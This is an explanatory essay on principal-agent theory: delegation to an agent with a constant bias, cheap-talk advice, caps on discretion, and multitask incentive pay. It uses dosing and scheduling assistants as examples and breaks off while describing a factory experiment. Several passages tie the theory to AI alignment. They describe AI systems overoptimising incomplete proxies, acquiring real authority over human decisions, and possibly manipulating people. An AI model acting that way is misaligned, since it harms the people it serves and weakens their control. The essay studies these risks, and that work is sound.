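# Agents with a shifted ideal point and agents with an incomplete proxy

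## Background: two ways an agent's goal can differ from its principal's

In economics, an agent is someone who decides or advises on behalf of another person or organisation, called the principal. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the examples of chief executives who rely on middle managers and politicians who rely on policy advisers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also treats an AI system as an agent, whose principal is the user, designer or company it acts for.

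The principal-agent problem arises because the agent's goal rarely coincides with the principal's. Researchers on AI alignment have met the same problem from their own side: when designers define a system's objective badly or incompletely, they face what economists, lawyers and political scientists already call a principal-agent problem, a parallel that *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) sets out. (For a machine, "goal" means only the objective that its choices maximise. The word implies nothing about inner wishes.)

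Economists and computer scientists have studied in some detail two of the ways an agent's goal can differ from its principal's. The agent's preferred outcome may differ from the principal's by a fixed amount, or the agent's goal may leave out some of the things the principal cares about.

### Two medical assistants

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant, human or software, to set painkiller doses. If she knew all the facts about each patient, the doctor would choose 40 milligrams for one and 70 for another. The assistant reads the same charts and responds to the same symptoms, but sets 45 and 75. For every patient, the assistant sets the dose five milligrams higher than the doctor would.

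Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher for outcomes a party likes better. For the patient who needs 40 milligrams, the doctor's utility peaks at 40 and falls on either side. That peak is her ideal point, the action she likes best given the facts. The assistant's utility has the same shape but peaks at 45. The distance between the two ideal points is known and stays at five milligrams whatever the facts, which is called a constant bias or a shifted ideal point. The assistant still gives less to patients who need less, and its error is the same in unusual cases as in ordinary ones.

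Now suppose the clinic's managers install a scheduling assistant and instruct it only to shorten waiting times. The doctor cares about waiting times too, but also about whether her diagnoses are right, whether patients understand their treatment and whether the nurses get a break. Each of these features of the outcome is an attribute. The objective that the assistant optimises, in place of everything the doctor wants, is a proxy. This one is an incomplete proxy because it depends on only one of her attributes. The others are omitted attributes.

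A manager may give such an incomplete instruction without being careless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list designer error, the difficulty of measuring some sources of value, and the cost of engineering among the reasons AI systems' objectives are incomplete. Their paper opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food.

At first the scheduling assistant may shorten waits without making anything else worse, for example by fixing room clashes if the clinic has been double-booking. Eventually it uses up that slack. The clinic has a limited number of doctors and hours, and these limits determine its feasible set, which is all the outcomes the assistant could bring about with the resources available. At the edge of that set, the attributes the doctor cares about trade off against each other. To shorten waits further, the assistant cuts consultations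 from fifteen minutes to ten, then to five. Its objective does not include missed diagnoses. At some point the doctor would have told it to stop, and everything after that point is overoptimisation, meaning that further gains in the proxy lower the principal's true value.

How bad this can get depends on each omitted attribute's lower bound, the worst level it can reach. Nurses cannot have less than zero minutes of break, so the harm from cutting breaks is limited. It is much less clear whether the harm from missed diagnoses has a limit, or how large that limit is.

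The scheduling assistant's error, unlike the dosing assistant's, varies with the facts and with what the assistant can change. On a quiet Tuesday, the assistant may arrange the appointment book exactly as the doctor would have, but during a flu epidemic its arrangement may be nothing like the doctor's.

An incomplete proxy also differs from a misweighted proxy, which includes every attribute but gives some of them the wrong weight. If the managers had told the assistant to count everything the doctor cares about, and to give waiting times ten times the weight she does, the clinic would still run faster than she wants. But the assistant would not make a small cut in waiting times if it caused a large enough loss in diagnoses.

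The same agent can have both a constant bias, which describes how its choices differ from what its principal wants, and an incomplete proxy, which describes what its objective contains. For example, the dosing assistant might overshoot by five milligrams because its makers scored pain relief and left out drowsiness. The overshoot may vary between patients, though, and this matters because the bias is constant only if the overshoot is the same for all of them.

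### Asking and delegating

Both assistants so far acted on their own. The doctor could instead have asked the dosing assistant for a recommendation and written the prescription herself, which would have made the assistant an adviser. Economists call such advice cheap talk when giving it has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff and the principal cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed Sender passes a signal, possibly a vague one, to a Receiver, who then takes an action that determines how well both do.

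A principal who delegates lets the agent choose the action, but can limit the options. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe a principal who commits to a set of decisions, from which an informed but biased agent chooses the one he prefers. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) give the example of a judge, who is the principal, and a jury, which is the agent and finds the facts. Many people believe that juries prefer reaching some verdict to reaching none, and that they may therefore compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear. The judge's instructions forbid this compromise. Jurors who think that a defendant may have committed murder, but are certain that he did not commit manslaughter, are not allowed to convict him of manslaughter.

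Delegation differs from asking for advice mainly in what the principal has promised. A principal who asks for advice can still do as she likes after hearing it, and the adviser knows this when choosing what to tell her. She gives up that freedom when she delegates. Anesi and Seidmann note that the optimal delegation problem is equivalent to a game of advice in which the principal first commits to a response to every message the agent might send.

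In practice, asking an agent can turn into delegating to him without anyone deciding that it should. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate. But if she knows little about the matter and their objectives don't conflict too much, she will rubber-stamp his proposal for fear of picking something worse. Overload has the same effect because it leaves her no time to learn about the matters she has to decide. They mention the external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives.

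This matters for AI systems that nominally only advise. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers give final approval. People now use AI systems in roles ranging from advice and writing help to tasks with limited human involvement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares the advisers that people pick for consultation, drafting and acting on their behalf.

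People often rely on agents whose goals differ from their own. They hand their savings to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who spend less time thinking about the case than they would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and explains them by two advantages that can outweigh a mismatch in values. The first is accuracy, which means that the agent has better beliefs about the world. The second is reach, which means that the agent has options, or gets into situations, that the principal does not. In one illustration, two people share the same beliefs and values, but one may open three boxes with uncertain prizes while the other may open those three and two more. That difference alone can make it sensible to let the second person choose. However, the additional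 options may be worse ones, and the paper lists sophisticated manipulation among the things that an AI system could do and a human could not.

A principal has more reason to delegate when an agent offers reach than when it offers accuracy. The agent can communicate at least some of its knowledge, so a principal who wants that knowledge can try asking for it, but the agent usually can't pass on its reach this way. If only a machine can place a thousand orders in a second, its advice about which orders to place is of little use to a person who has to type them in.

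Delegation also demands less of the principal's attention and can lead the agent to become better informed. Ball and Gao point out that managers and policy advisers often start out knowing no more than the principal. Learning more takes effort, and they have little reason to make it if they have no say in the decision. But delegation also means losing control. The principal can use the agent's knowledge only by giving him discretion, which the agent can use to steer the decision toward his own preferences. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegation with communication and works out when a principal should prefer to hand over control.

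### Where the two pictures come from

The constant bias goes back to Bengt Holmström. Ball and Gao credit him with introducing the delegation problem in 1977, and his *On the Theory of Delegation* circulated as a discussion paper before it was published in 1984. In the version that Anesi and Seidmann restate, a single number, the state, sums up the facts, and only the agent observes it. The principal's ideal decision equals the state, and the agent's ideal decision is a fixed amount above it in every state. Crawford and Sobel used the same case as the benchmark example in their theory of advice, and they and Holmström cite each other.

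Holmström also worked on the problem of the omitted attribute. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, he and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure well. They began from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later modeled the same kind of gap for AI systems, with a human who cares about many attributes and a robot whose objective depends on only some of them. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Unlike the worker in the 1991 model, whose dislike of effort and risk also shapes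 what he does, the robot has only its proxy, which is its sole connection to what the human wants.

### Whether the results carry over

Economists know a good deal about agents with a constant bias, and researchers have begun to draw on that knowledge to study AI agents. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when AI agents act for people, cites Holmström, Crawford and Sobel, Aghion and Tirole, and Dessein as its background on delegation. The question is whether the results for a slightly biased agent also hold for an agent with an incomplete goal.

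The classic models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems. Their doubt is about the size of the offset. A doctor who cannot tell whether the dosing assistant overshoots by five milligrams or ten still knows what kind of mistake to expect. In the scheduling assistant's case, the more basic doubt is whether there is an offset at all.

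In the delegation models, an agent is "slightly biased" when its ideal point is a small distance from its principal's, and that distance is a single number. It is much harder to say whether an agent is only slightly off when its objective covers thirty-nine of the forty things its principal cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under conditions they spell out, optimising an objective with even one omission can drive the principal's utility arbitrarily low. In those cases, the number of attributes covered is a poor guide to how far off the agent is. But if leaving out drowsiness adds the same five milligrams to every patient's dose, the omission produces the kind of agent Holmström described, and his results should hold for it with little change.

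## The shifted ideal point: an agent with a constant, known bias

Economists mostly study the shifted ideal point in one small model. Ball and Gao report that much of the work on delegation uses it, and Kolotilin, Li and Li (2012), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, say that the usual example in work on communication is nearly the same model.

As in Holmström's delegation problem, only the agent sees the state θ, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The action is a number y. The principal's loss is (y − θ)² and the agent's is (y − θ − b)², where b is the bias. The principal's ideal point is θ and the agent's is θ + b, and doubling the distance from an ideal point quadruples the loss. In the example of the doctor and her dosing assistant, 0 is no painkiller and 1 is 100 milligrams. If the assistant's ideal dose is 10 milligrams higher than the doctor's, b =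 0.1.

### What each arrangement costs

A doctor who decides alone knows only that the right dose lies between 0 and 100 milligrams. Her best choice is 50 milligrams, and her expected loss is the average of (1/2 − θ)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root is about 0.29, so her typical error is about 29 milligrams.

If she delegates without restriction, the assistant chooses θ + b for every patient. The error is always b, so the loss is b², or 0.010.

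Advice takes more work. The obvious plan is to ask the assistant for a dose and subtract ten milligrams. That works if the assistant follows a fixed rule, but the model's agent anticipates the correction. For a patient who needs 40 milligrams it wants 50, so if it expects the doctor to subtract ten it reports 60. She would then have to subtract twenty, and it would report 70. No exact report survives this. Crawford and Sobel showed that a coarse one can: in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.)

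The lengths of the intervals follow from two conditions. First, the doctor knows only which interval the state lies in, so she picks the midpoint. Second, when the state lies on the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would send the wrong one for states close by. At a boundary a, the agent wants a + b, so a + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length l and the upper one length m, the halfway point lies (m − l)/4 above the boundary. This distance must equal b, so m = l + 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

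This growth limits the number of messages. With N intervals, the added lengths total 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b, which must be below 1 for the intervals to fit between 0 and 1. At b = 0.1, the total is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three. So the assistant can tell the doctor only whether the patient needs less or more than 30 milligrams, and she prescribes 15 or 65. For a patient who needs exactly 30, the assistant would like 40, which is 25 away from either dose.

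An interval of length l contributes l³/12 to the expected loss, because the state falls in it with probability l and the average squared distance from its midpoint is l²/12. Adding up the intervals gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the loss that N equal intervals would give, and the rest is the loss added by their unequal lengths. For b = 0.1 and N = 2, the total is 0.021 + 0.010 = 0.031. Going from N − 1 messages to N lowers the total exactly when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, which is also the condition for an equilibrium with N messages to exist. The lowest loss possible with advice is therefore 0.031 here. There is always another equilibrium in which the doctor ignores everything she hears and the assistant has no reason to say anything useful.

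### A cap on the agent's choice

Unrestricted delegation is wasteful at the top of the range. For a patient who needs 95 milligrams the assistant prescribes 105, which the doctor would not choose for anybody. She can forbid doses above some cap c. The assistant then chooses θ + b where the cap allows it, and c otherwise, which gives an expected loss of

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The term b²(c − b) is the loss from states below c − b, where the cap does not bind, and the rest is the loss from states above c − b. The derivative of the total loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at the best cap, c = 1 − b.

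At b = 0.1 the best cap is 0.9, or 90 milligrams, and it binds for patients who need more than 80 milligrams. Those patients need 90 on average, so the cap is the dose the doctor would choose if she knew only that a patient needed more than 80. Ball and Gao give the same condition for a wider class of models. Among these patients the error is now spread evenly between ten milligrams too much and ten too little, and its average square is b²/3 instead of b². They make up a share 2b of all patients, so the expected loss is (1 − 2b)b² + 2b·b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³. That is about 0.0087, or 13 percent less than under unrestricted delegation.

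A more biased agent gets a lower cap. When b reaches 1/2, the cap is also 1/2. The agent wants at least that much in every state, so it always chooses the cap. The loss is then 1/12, the same as if the principal had decided alone.

In the uniform model, a more complicated restriction would not do better than a cap. In *On the Theory of Delegation*, as Kolotilin and colleagues recount, Holmström showed that a principal who can fully commit does best by restricting the set of decisions and letting the agent choose from it. Ball and Gao credit him with the proof that the best set in the uniform model is an interval. To see why a gap in the permitted doses wouldn't help, suppose the doctor forbade everything between 40 and 50 milligrams. The assistant would round some patients down to 40 and as many up to 50, so the average overshoot would stay at ten milligrams and the rounding would add noise.

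Later work found that intervals remain best well beyond this example. With a constant bias, Ball and Gao require only that the probability density of the state not fall too steeply as the state rises, and a smaller bias allows a steeper fall. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No. Transfers*, studied a bias that changes linearly with the state. According to Ball and Gao, an interval is still best in that case if the bias is not very sensitive to the state, but if it is very sensitive, the principal does best to permit just two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek found conditions for an interval to be optimal and showed that sufficiently aligned preferences satisfy them.

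All of this depends on the principal keeping her word. Once the assistant has prescribed 50 milligrams, the doctor can work out that the patient needs 40, and if the assistant expects her to change the prescription, it becomes cheap talk again. A right of veto can therefore do harm, even though it is meant as a safeguard. Dessein finds that keeping one typically lowers the principal's expected utility unless the conflict is extreme.

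Kolotilin and colleagues study a weaker kind of promise. Their principal can rule out some decisions in advance but cannot promise to follow the agent's choice among the rest. A financial company does something like this when it sets its managers' software to block trades in certain products at certain prices. With this power, the principal does strictly better than with cheap talk, and in the example with a uniform state she does about as well as under the best delegation. Repeated dealings may also substitute for a contract. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) model a long-lived principal who faces a series of short-lived agents, and find that delegation up to a threshold is optimal when biases are small.

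### Why delegating beats asking

The formulas give these expected losses for five sizes of bias. The number of messages that the adviser can credibly use stands in brackets.

| Bias b | Agent chooses freely | Agent chooses under the best cap | Principal acts on advice | Principal decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 (7) | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 (3) | 0.0833 |
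| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 (2) | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 (2) | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 (1) | 0.0833 |

Dessein shows that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform model, her uncertainty is the standard deviation of the state, the square root of 1/12, or about 0.289. Unrestricted delegation beats deciding alone exactly when b is smaller than that. It also beats advice whenever advice is informative, because with two or more messages the term containing b in the advice formula is at least b², the loss under delegation, and the formula adds another 1/(12N²). From b = 0.25 upward only one message is possible, so asking is no better than deciding alone. Above 0.289 she should no longer delegate without restrictions,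 though delegating with a cap on the agent's decision still beats deciding alone until b reaches 0.5.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, point out that under cheap talk the principal loses only information because of the bias, and the action she takes is unbiased. Under delegation the agent uses all the information, but every action is off by b. When b is small, the loss from delegation is much smaller than the loss from cheap talk, because squaring b shrinks it further. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the loss from delegation a hundred times smaller, but the loss from cheap talk only about nine times smaller. For very small biases, the loss from cheap talk is close to b/3. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, counts among Dessein's central insights that the principal prefers to delegate when the conflict is small, even though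 advice becomes more informative as the conflict shrinks.

The result is less robust than it may look, and none of the known exceptions requires a more hostile agent. Garfagnini and colleagues study a decision with only two options, such as accepting or rejecting a loan, where a coarse message is all the principal can use. When the bias is small, she follows the agent's recommendation and gets the same outcome as by delegating. When it is large and she would reject the loan on her own judgment, she ignores him and does better than by delegating. If she has some information of her own, asking the agent is strictly better than delegating. Dessein's ranking therefore requires an action that can vary finely, such as a dose, so that a vague message leaves out information the principal could use.

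*Informational control and organizational design* shows that the ranking also reverses if the principal can limit what the agent learns. In the uniform model, suppose the dosing assistant sees only which of five equal bands a patient falls into, each 20 milligrams wide. For a patient in the band from 40 to 60, it would like to give 60. An honest report gets the patient 50 and a report of the next band up gets 70, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The doctor's loss is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, which is a third of her loss under unrestricted delegation and also well below her loss under capped delegation. Communication through an intermediary can also beat delegation. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, this happens for some range of disagreement when a minister hears a junior official through a senior one who is biased in the opposite direction.

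### What the model takes for granted

Economists chose this form largely because they can solve it by hand. A lecturer in a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare makes the state uniform "just to make things easy". With a uniform state, the best response to any interval is its midpoint. Quadratic losses split into a squared average error plus a variance, and a constant bias makes the intervals grow by equal steps. Crawford and Sobel's general theory rests on weaker assumptions. As Kolotilin and colleagues describe it, each party's utility must have a single peak, both peaks must rise with the state, and the agent's must always lie above the principal's. The coarse messages follow from those conditions, but the figures in the table and the simple link between a small bias and a small loss depend on the special form.

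The special form adds the assumption that the agent's action follows the state one for one. If the assistant instead responds to each difference between patients twice as strongly as the doctor would, while its average overshoot stays at ten milligrams, its ideal dose is 2θ − 0.4. Unrestricted delegation to this assistant gives an expected loss of 0.01 + 1/12, or 0.093, so the doctor would do better to give every patient 50 milligrams. The average overshoot is the same as before, so it is almost no help in deciding whether to delegate.

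The agent also has a stopping point, which makes its choices informative. It wants more than the principal, but only by b, and it dislikes going past θ + b as much as falling short of it. An agent who always wanted more would take the highest permitted dose for every patient. The list alone would then determine the dose, and the doctor could do no better than to set the cap at 50 milligrams, for a loss of 1/12. Garfagnini and colleagues equate preferences that do not depend on the state with an infinite bias. An agent whose objective omits an attribute may also have no stopping point, in which case unrestricted delegation can go from the best arrangement to the worst.

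Under unrestricted delegation the loss is b² in every state, so the average loss equals the worst loss. A doctor who checks twenty routine patients and finds that her assistant overshoots by ten milligrams each time knows how large her loss will be even on the strangest case. The loss also shrinks to zero with b. Halving the bias divides the loss by four, and she can make the loss as small as she likes by finding an agent whose ideal point is close enough to hers. Neither property is guaranteed when the agent's goal is similar to hers only in some looser sense.

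The agent in this model sees the state exactly and at no cost. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty in which the agent sees only one dimension of the state. It is then ambiguous whether the principal should ask or delegate, even when the bias is small. In Ball and Gao's model, information is costly to the agent, which changes the shape of the best restriction. If the bias is small, the principal should rule out the decision the agent would favour if he learned nothing, along with those near it, so that staying uninformed is less attractive. For a range of costs, she prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because when the two would favour different decisions without information, she can make staying uninformed worse for him with less loss to herself.

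Finally, the principal has to know b, both to set the cap and to decide whether to delegate. Garfagnini and colleagues cite an earlier result of Ottaviani's in which uncertainty about the bias makes asking better than delegating. That must depend heavily on how large the bias might be, because the expected loss from unrestricted delegation is the average of b² over the possible biases. A doctor who thinks that her assistant overshoots by either five milligrams or ten, with equal odds, expects to lose about 0.006 by delegating. She would expect to lose 0.016 by asking for advice, even if she were certain that the overshoot was only five. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a principal who doesn't know the bias should still set one cap for every agent, whatever the distribution of their preferences, if her utility is sufficiently concave, meaning that large errors hurt her disproportionately.

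## Unmeasured tasks: what incentive theory says about rewarding part of a job

Economists know the human version of the scheduling assistant's problem well, because employers often pay people for the part of a job they can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem to explain why firms use so little performance pay. Earlier models mostly treated a job as one task, on which the agent works harder if his pay depends more on the result. The main drawback of a large bonus in those models was risk, since a cautious worker dislikes an income that depends partly on luck. That left unexplained why so many people earn a fixed wage even where employers can measure their output well.

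### How a bonus moves effort between tasks

In the 1991 model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. His efforts bring the principal a benefit B and cost him C, both measured in money. The principal sees only a noisy measure x of some of these efforts, and pays him a fixed wage plus β times x. The agent values this contract at his expected pay minus C and a risk premium of ½rβ²σ², where r is his risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise. The fixed wage only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best bonus rate β maximizes their joint surplus, B − C − ½rβ²σ², given how the agent responds to it.

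A constant rate per unit has a practical advantage besides simplifying the mathematics. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if she has already reached the target or has no hope of reaching it, she may hold sales over to the next month. At a constant rate, she earns the same for one more sale on any day.

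Consider a teacher who divides his time between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which nothing measures. He does some of the second kind of teaching without being paid extra for it. But his energy is limited, and each additional hour of drilling leads him to cut s hours of the other kind. If an additional hour of drilling is worth D to the school and an hour of creative teaching is worth E, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate comes to

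β = (D − sE) / (1 + rσ²k),

where k is large if the teacher responds little to pay. The denominator contains the old argument about risk. The numerator is new, and it is the value of an hour of drilling minus the value of the creative teaching that the hour displaces.

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so that σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. Let D be 40 dollars, E 60 dollars and s one half. The best rate is then 10 dollars an hour, although an hour of drilling is worth 40. If E rises to 100 dollars, the formula gives minus 10, and the school would like to penalise good test results. If the teacher could lower his pupils' scores at no loss to himself, a penalty wouldn't work, and the best the school could do is pay nothing for the scores. Even perfect accuracy is therefore not enough reason to pay teachers by test results.

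Work on one task can also make another easier. If practice in reading made it easier to teach pupils to argue, s would be negative, and the school should pay more for reading than it is worth on its own.

### The home contractor

Commercial construction contracts often reward the builder for finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the household. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to how well the customer can check the rest of the work. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor its quality. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which she can't measure.

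To model the homeowner's problem, they assume that the contractor doesn't care which task he spends an hour on, so C depends only on his total hours. They also assume that people like working up to a point, so C falls until the contractor has worked T hours and then rises. He will therefore work T hours for a fixed wage.

Let u be the hours the contractor spends on the unmeasured qualities and m the hours he spends on finishing promptly. The homeowner's benefit B(u, m) rises with both, but is zero if u is zero, however quickly he finishes. By Proposition 1, the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. The proof compares zero, positive and negative bonus rates.

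If β is zero, the contractor works T hours and does not mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for the division she likes best. That division puts u* hours into unmeasured work and T − u* into measured work. The surplus is B(u*, T − u*) − C(T), and the first term is positive.

If β is positive, he is paid for an hour spent on speed but not for an hour spent on detail, which takes the same effort. He therefore sets u to zero, which makes B zero too, and the surplus is −C(m) minus any charge for risk. Since C is lowest at T, the surplus is at most −C(T), so the bonus eliminates the entire benefit B(u*, T − u*).

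If β is negative, he spends no time on speed. The surplus is then at most B(T, 0) − C(T), and the homeowner could have asked for that division of time under a fixed wage. So no bonus, positive or negative, does better than a fixed wage. The argument doesn't depend on r, so the result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

The size of the bonus hardly matters, since even one dollar an hour for speed ends the contractor's indifference and leads him to spend no time on detail. Real builders presumably have habits and some pride in their work, which would make the shift more gradual, as in the teacher's case. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention that the clauses may be missing because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void any agreed completion date.

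The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. If he disliked every hour of it, T would be zero, a fixed wage would get the homeowner nothing, and she would lose nothing by offering a bonus instead. The proof also assumes that he doesn't care how he divides his time, since otherwise he might not follow her wishes under the fixed wage. Finally, it assumes that the neglected task is essential. If a quick, careless job were worth half as much as a careful one, the extra hours a bonus buys could make up for the carelessness.

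### What employers do instead

A principal who gives up the bonus can still direct effort in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept what remained. Managers of company-owned restaurants, which were otherwise very similar, typically had no explicit incentive tied to profit or sales. They argue that a manager with a large sales bonus might run down the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, while a franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to look after it.

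Employers can also split the job. If one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, a strong bonus for the first person takes no effort away from the other tasks. This is not always possible. A school could hire separate teachers for drilling and for discussion, but a homeowner cannot easily hire one builder to work fast and another to be careful.

Employers can also use rules in place of incentive pay. A salesperson on commission loses money whenever she runs a private errand during working hours, so her employer can leave the decision to her. An official on a fixed wage loses no pay for the same errand, so the model predicts stricter limits on how he uses his time.

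### Distortion as an angle

Proposition 1 describes an extreme case, and most measures are neither perfect nor useless. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) credits Baker with showing that an angle can represent how well a measure matches what the principal values.

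Let a be the list of the agent's efforts, one for each task. The list f gives the value to the principal of a unit of effort on each task, and the list g gives the amount that unit adds to the measure. The value of the agent's work is f·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its value per unit. Measured performance is g·a. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, or half the sum of the squared efforts. This setup omits random error for now.

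The agent chooses a to maximise βg·a − |a|²/2. At the margin, effort on task i adds βgᵢ per unit to his bonus and aᵢ per unit to the effort term |a|²/2. He stops when the two are equal, so a = βg. Changing the bonus rate β scales his effort on every task by the same factor, so how he divides his effort among tasks depends only on the measure g.

Putting a = βg into f·a − |a|²/2 gives a joint surplus of

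β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2.

This is largest at β = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). Since f·g = |f||g|cos φ, where φ is the angle between f and g, the best attainable surplus is

(|f|²/2) cos²φ.

A principal who could dictate every effort would choose a = f and get |f|²/2. So cos²φ is the share of that surplus she can get with this measure. She gets all of it if f and g point the same way, and none if they are at right angles.

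If two tasks have equal value but only the first counts towards the measure, then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle between these vectors is 45 degrees, and the best bonus rate is 1. The agent puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, which produces a surplus of 1/2 out of a possible 1.

A measure can do equally badly by rewarding a task that has no value. In an example from Holmström's lecture, only the first task has value but the agent can raise the measure through either, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is again 45 degrees, and the principal again gets half of what is possible. Holmström compares the worthless task to the one at Wells Fargo, where managers who had to meet daily sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and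 lost much of its reputation.

In this model, an incomplete proxy is the limiting case of a misweighted one. With two equally valuable tasks, raising the second task's weight in the measure from zero to a tenth of its proper value raises the principal's share of the surplus from 50 percent to 60, and the share changes continuously as the weight approaches zero. The loss from omitting one task can also be very small. When an agent's measure covers thirty-nine of forty equally valuable tasks, cos²φ is 39/40, and the principal loses 2.5 percent of the surplus.

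That is far from the arbitrarily large loss that a single omission can cause in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In the angle model, effort starts at zero, and work on one task does not make another harder. The agent therefore puts no effort into an omitted task but takes nothing away from it. The home contractor, in contrast, withdraws care he would have given for a fixed wage.

Random error adds β²rσ²/2 to the cost of a bonus and changes the best rate to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²). The principal may then have to choose between a precise measure that is poorly aligned with f and a noisy one that is well aligned. With f = (1, 1), the precise measure g = (1, 0) gives a surplus of 1/2. The complete but noisy measure g = (1, 1) gives 2/(2 + rσ²), which is larger when rσ² is below 2. Baker argues that many complicated questions in the design of incentive contracts reduce to this trade-off.

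In Thiele's version, the agent can never pay the principal anything, so she cannot offset his bonuses with a low fixed wage. She therefore halves the bonus rate, and her profit is half of what the formula above gives. The angle still measures the loss from distortion.

### Why the strength of the incentive matters

With a constant bias, the agent's error does not depend on how strongly he wants his preferred outcome. If the dosing assistant's loss from every wrong dose were ten times larger, it would still prescribe ten milligrams too much. With a distorted measure, the agent directs his effort wrongly, and a higher bonus rate makes him exert more effort in that same direction. His effort is βg, so doubling β also doubles the part that does not serve the principal.

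The table gives the joint surplus at several bonus rates for three measures. The first measure leaves out one of two valuable tasks. The second includes a worthless task along with a valuable one. The third includes a task that does as much harm as the other does good, with f = (1, −1) and g = (1, 1).

| Bonus rate β | Valuable task left out | Worthless task included | Harmful task included |
|---|---|---|---|
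| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | −4 | −12 | −16 |

A principal who can set the rate can always avoid a negative surplus by paying no bonus. With the first two measures, a moderate rate does better than no bonus. But she needs to know roughly how distorted the measure is, since a rate of 1 is ideal with the first and eliminates the whole gain with the second. Telling the agent to push the measure as high as possible amounts to choosing an unlimited β, and the surplus can then fall without limit.

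The surplus in the first column falls because the agent's effort eventually costs more than it yields, and the principal has to compensate him for it. Her own benefit keeps rising with β, because he does more of something she values, so this is not yet overoptimisation.

The tasks in these models can also represent situations. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss an earlier model of Baker's in which an agent makes different decisions in different states, and his employer cannot tell from the accounts which state he was in. They show that planning what to do in each state is mathematically the same as dividing effort among tasks. A bonus then makes the agent work too much in states where the performance measure overrates his contribution and too little where it underrates it, so his error varies with the state.

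### What happens when factories pay for quantity

The theory is hard to test because workers usually know that someone will check the quality of their work. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by choosing jobs in five factories in Fujian, China, where managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it and did not record who made each item. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks and fitting components into clock modules.

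After a baseline round, every worker had one round with a bonus and one without, in random order, each lasting six to eight hours. In the bonus round, workers earned extra pay for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent above normal output. They did not know that they were in an experiment, or that inspectors were checking every item and tracing defects to individual workers.

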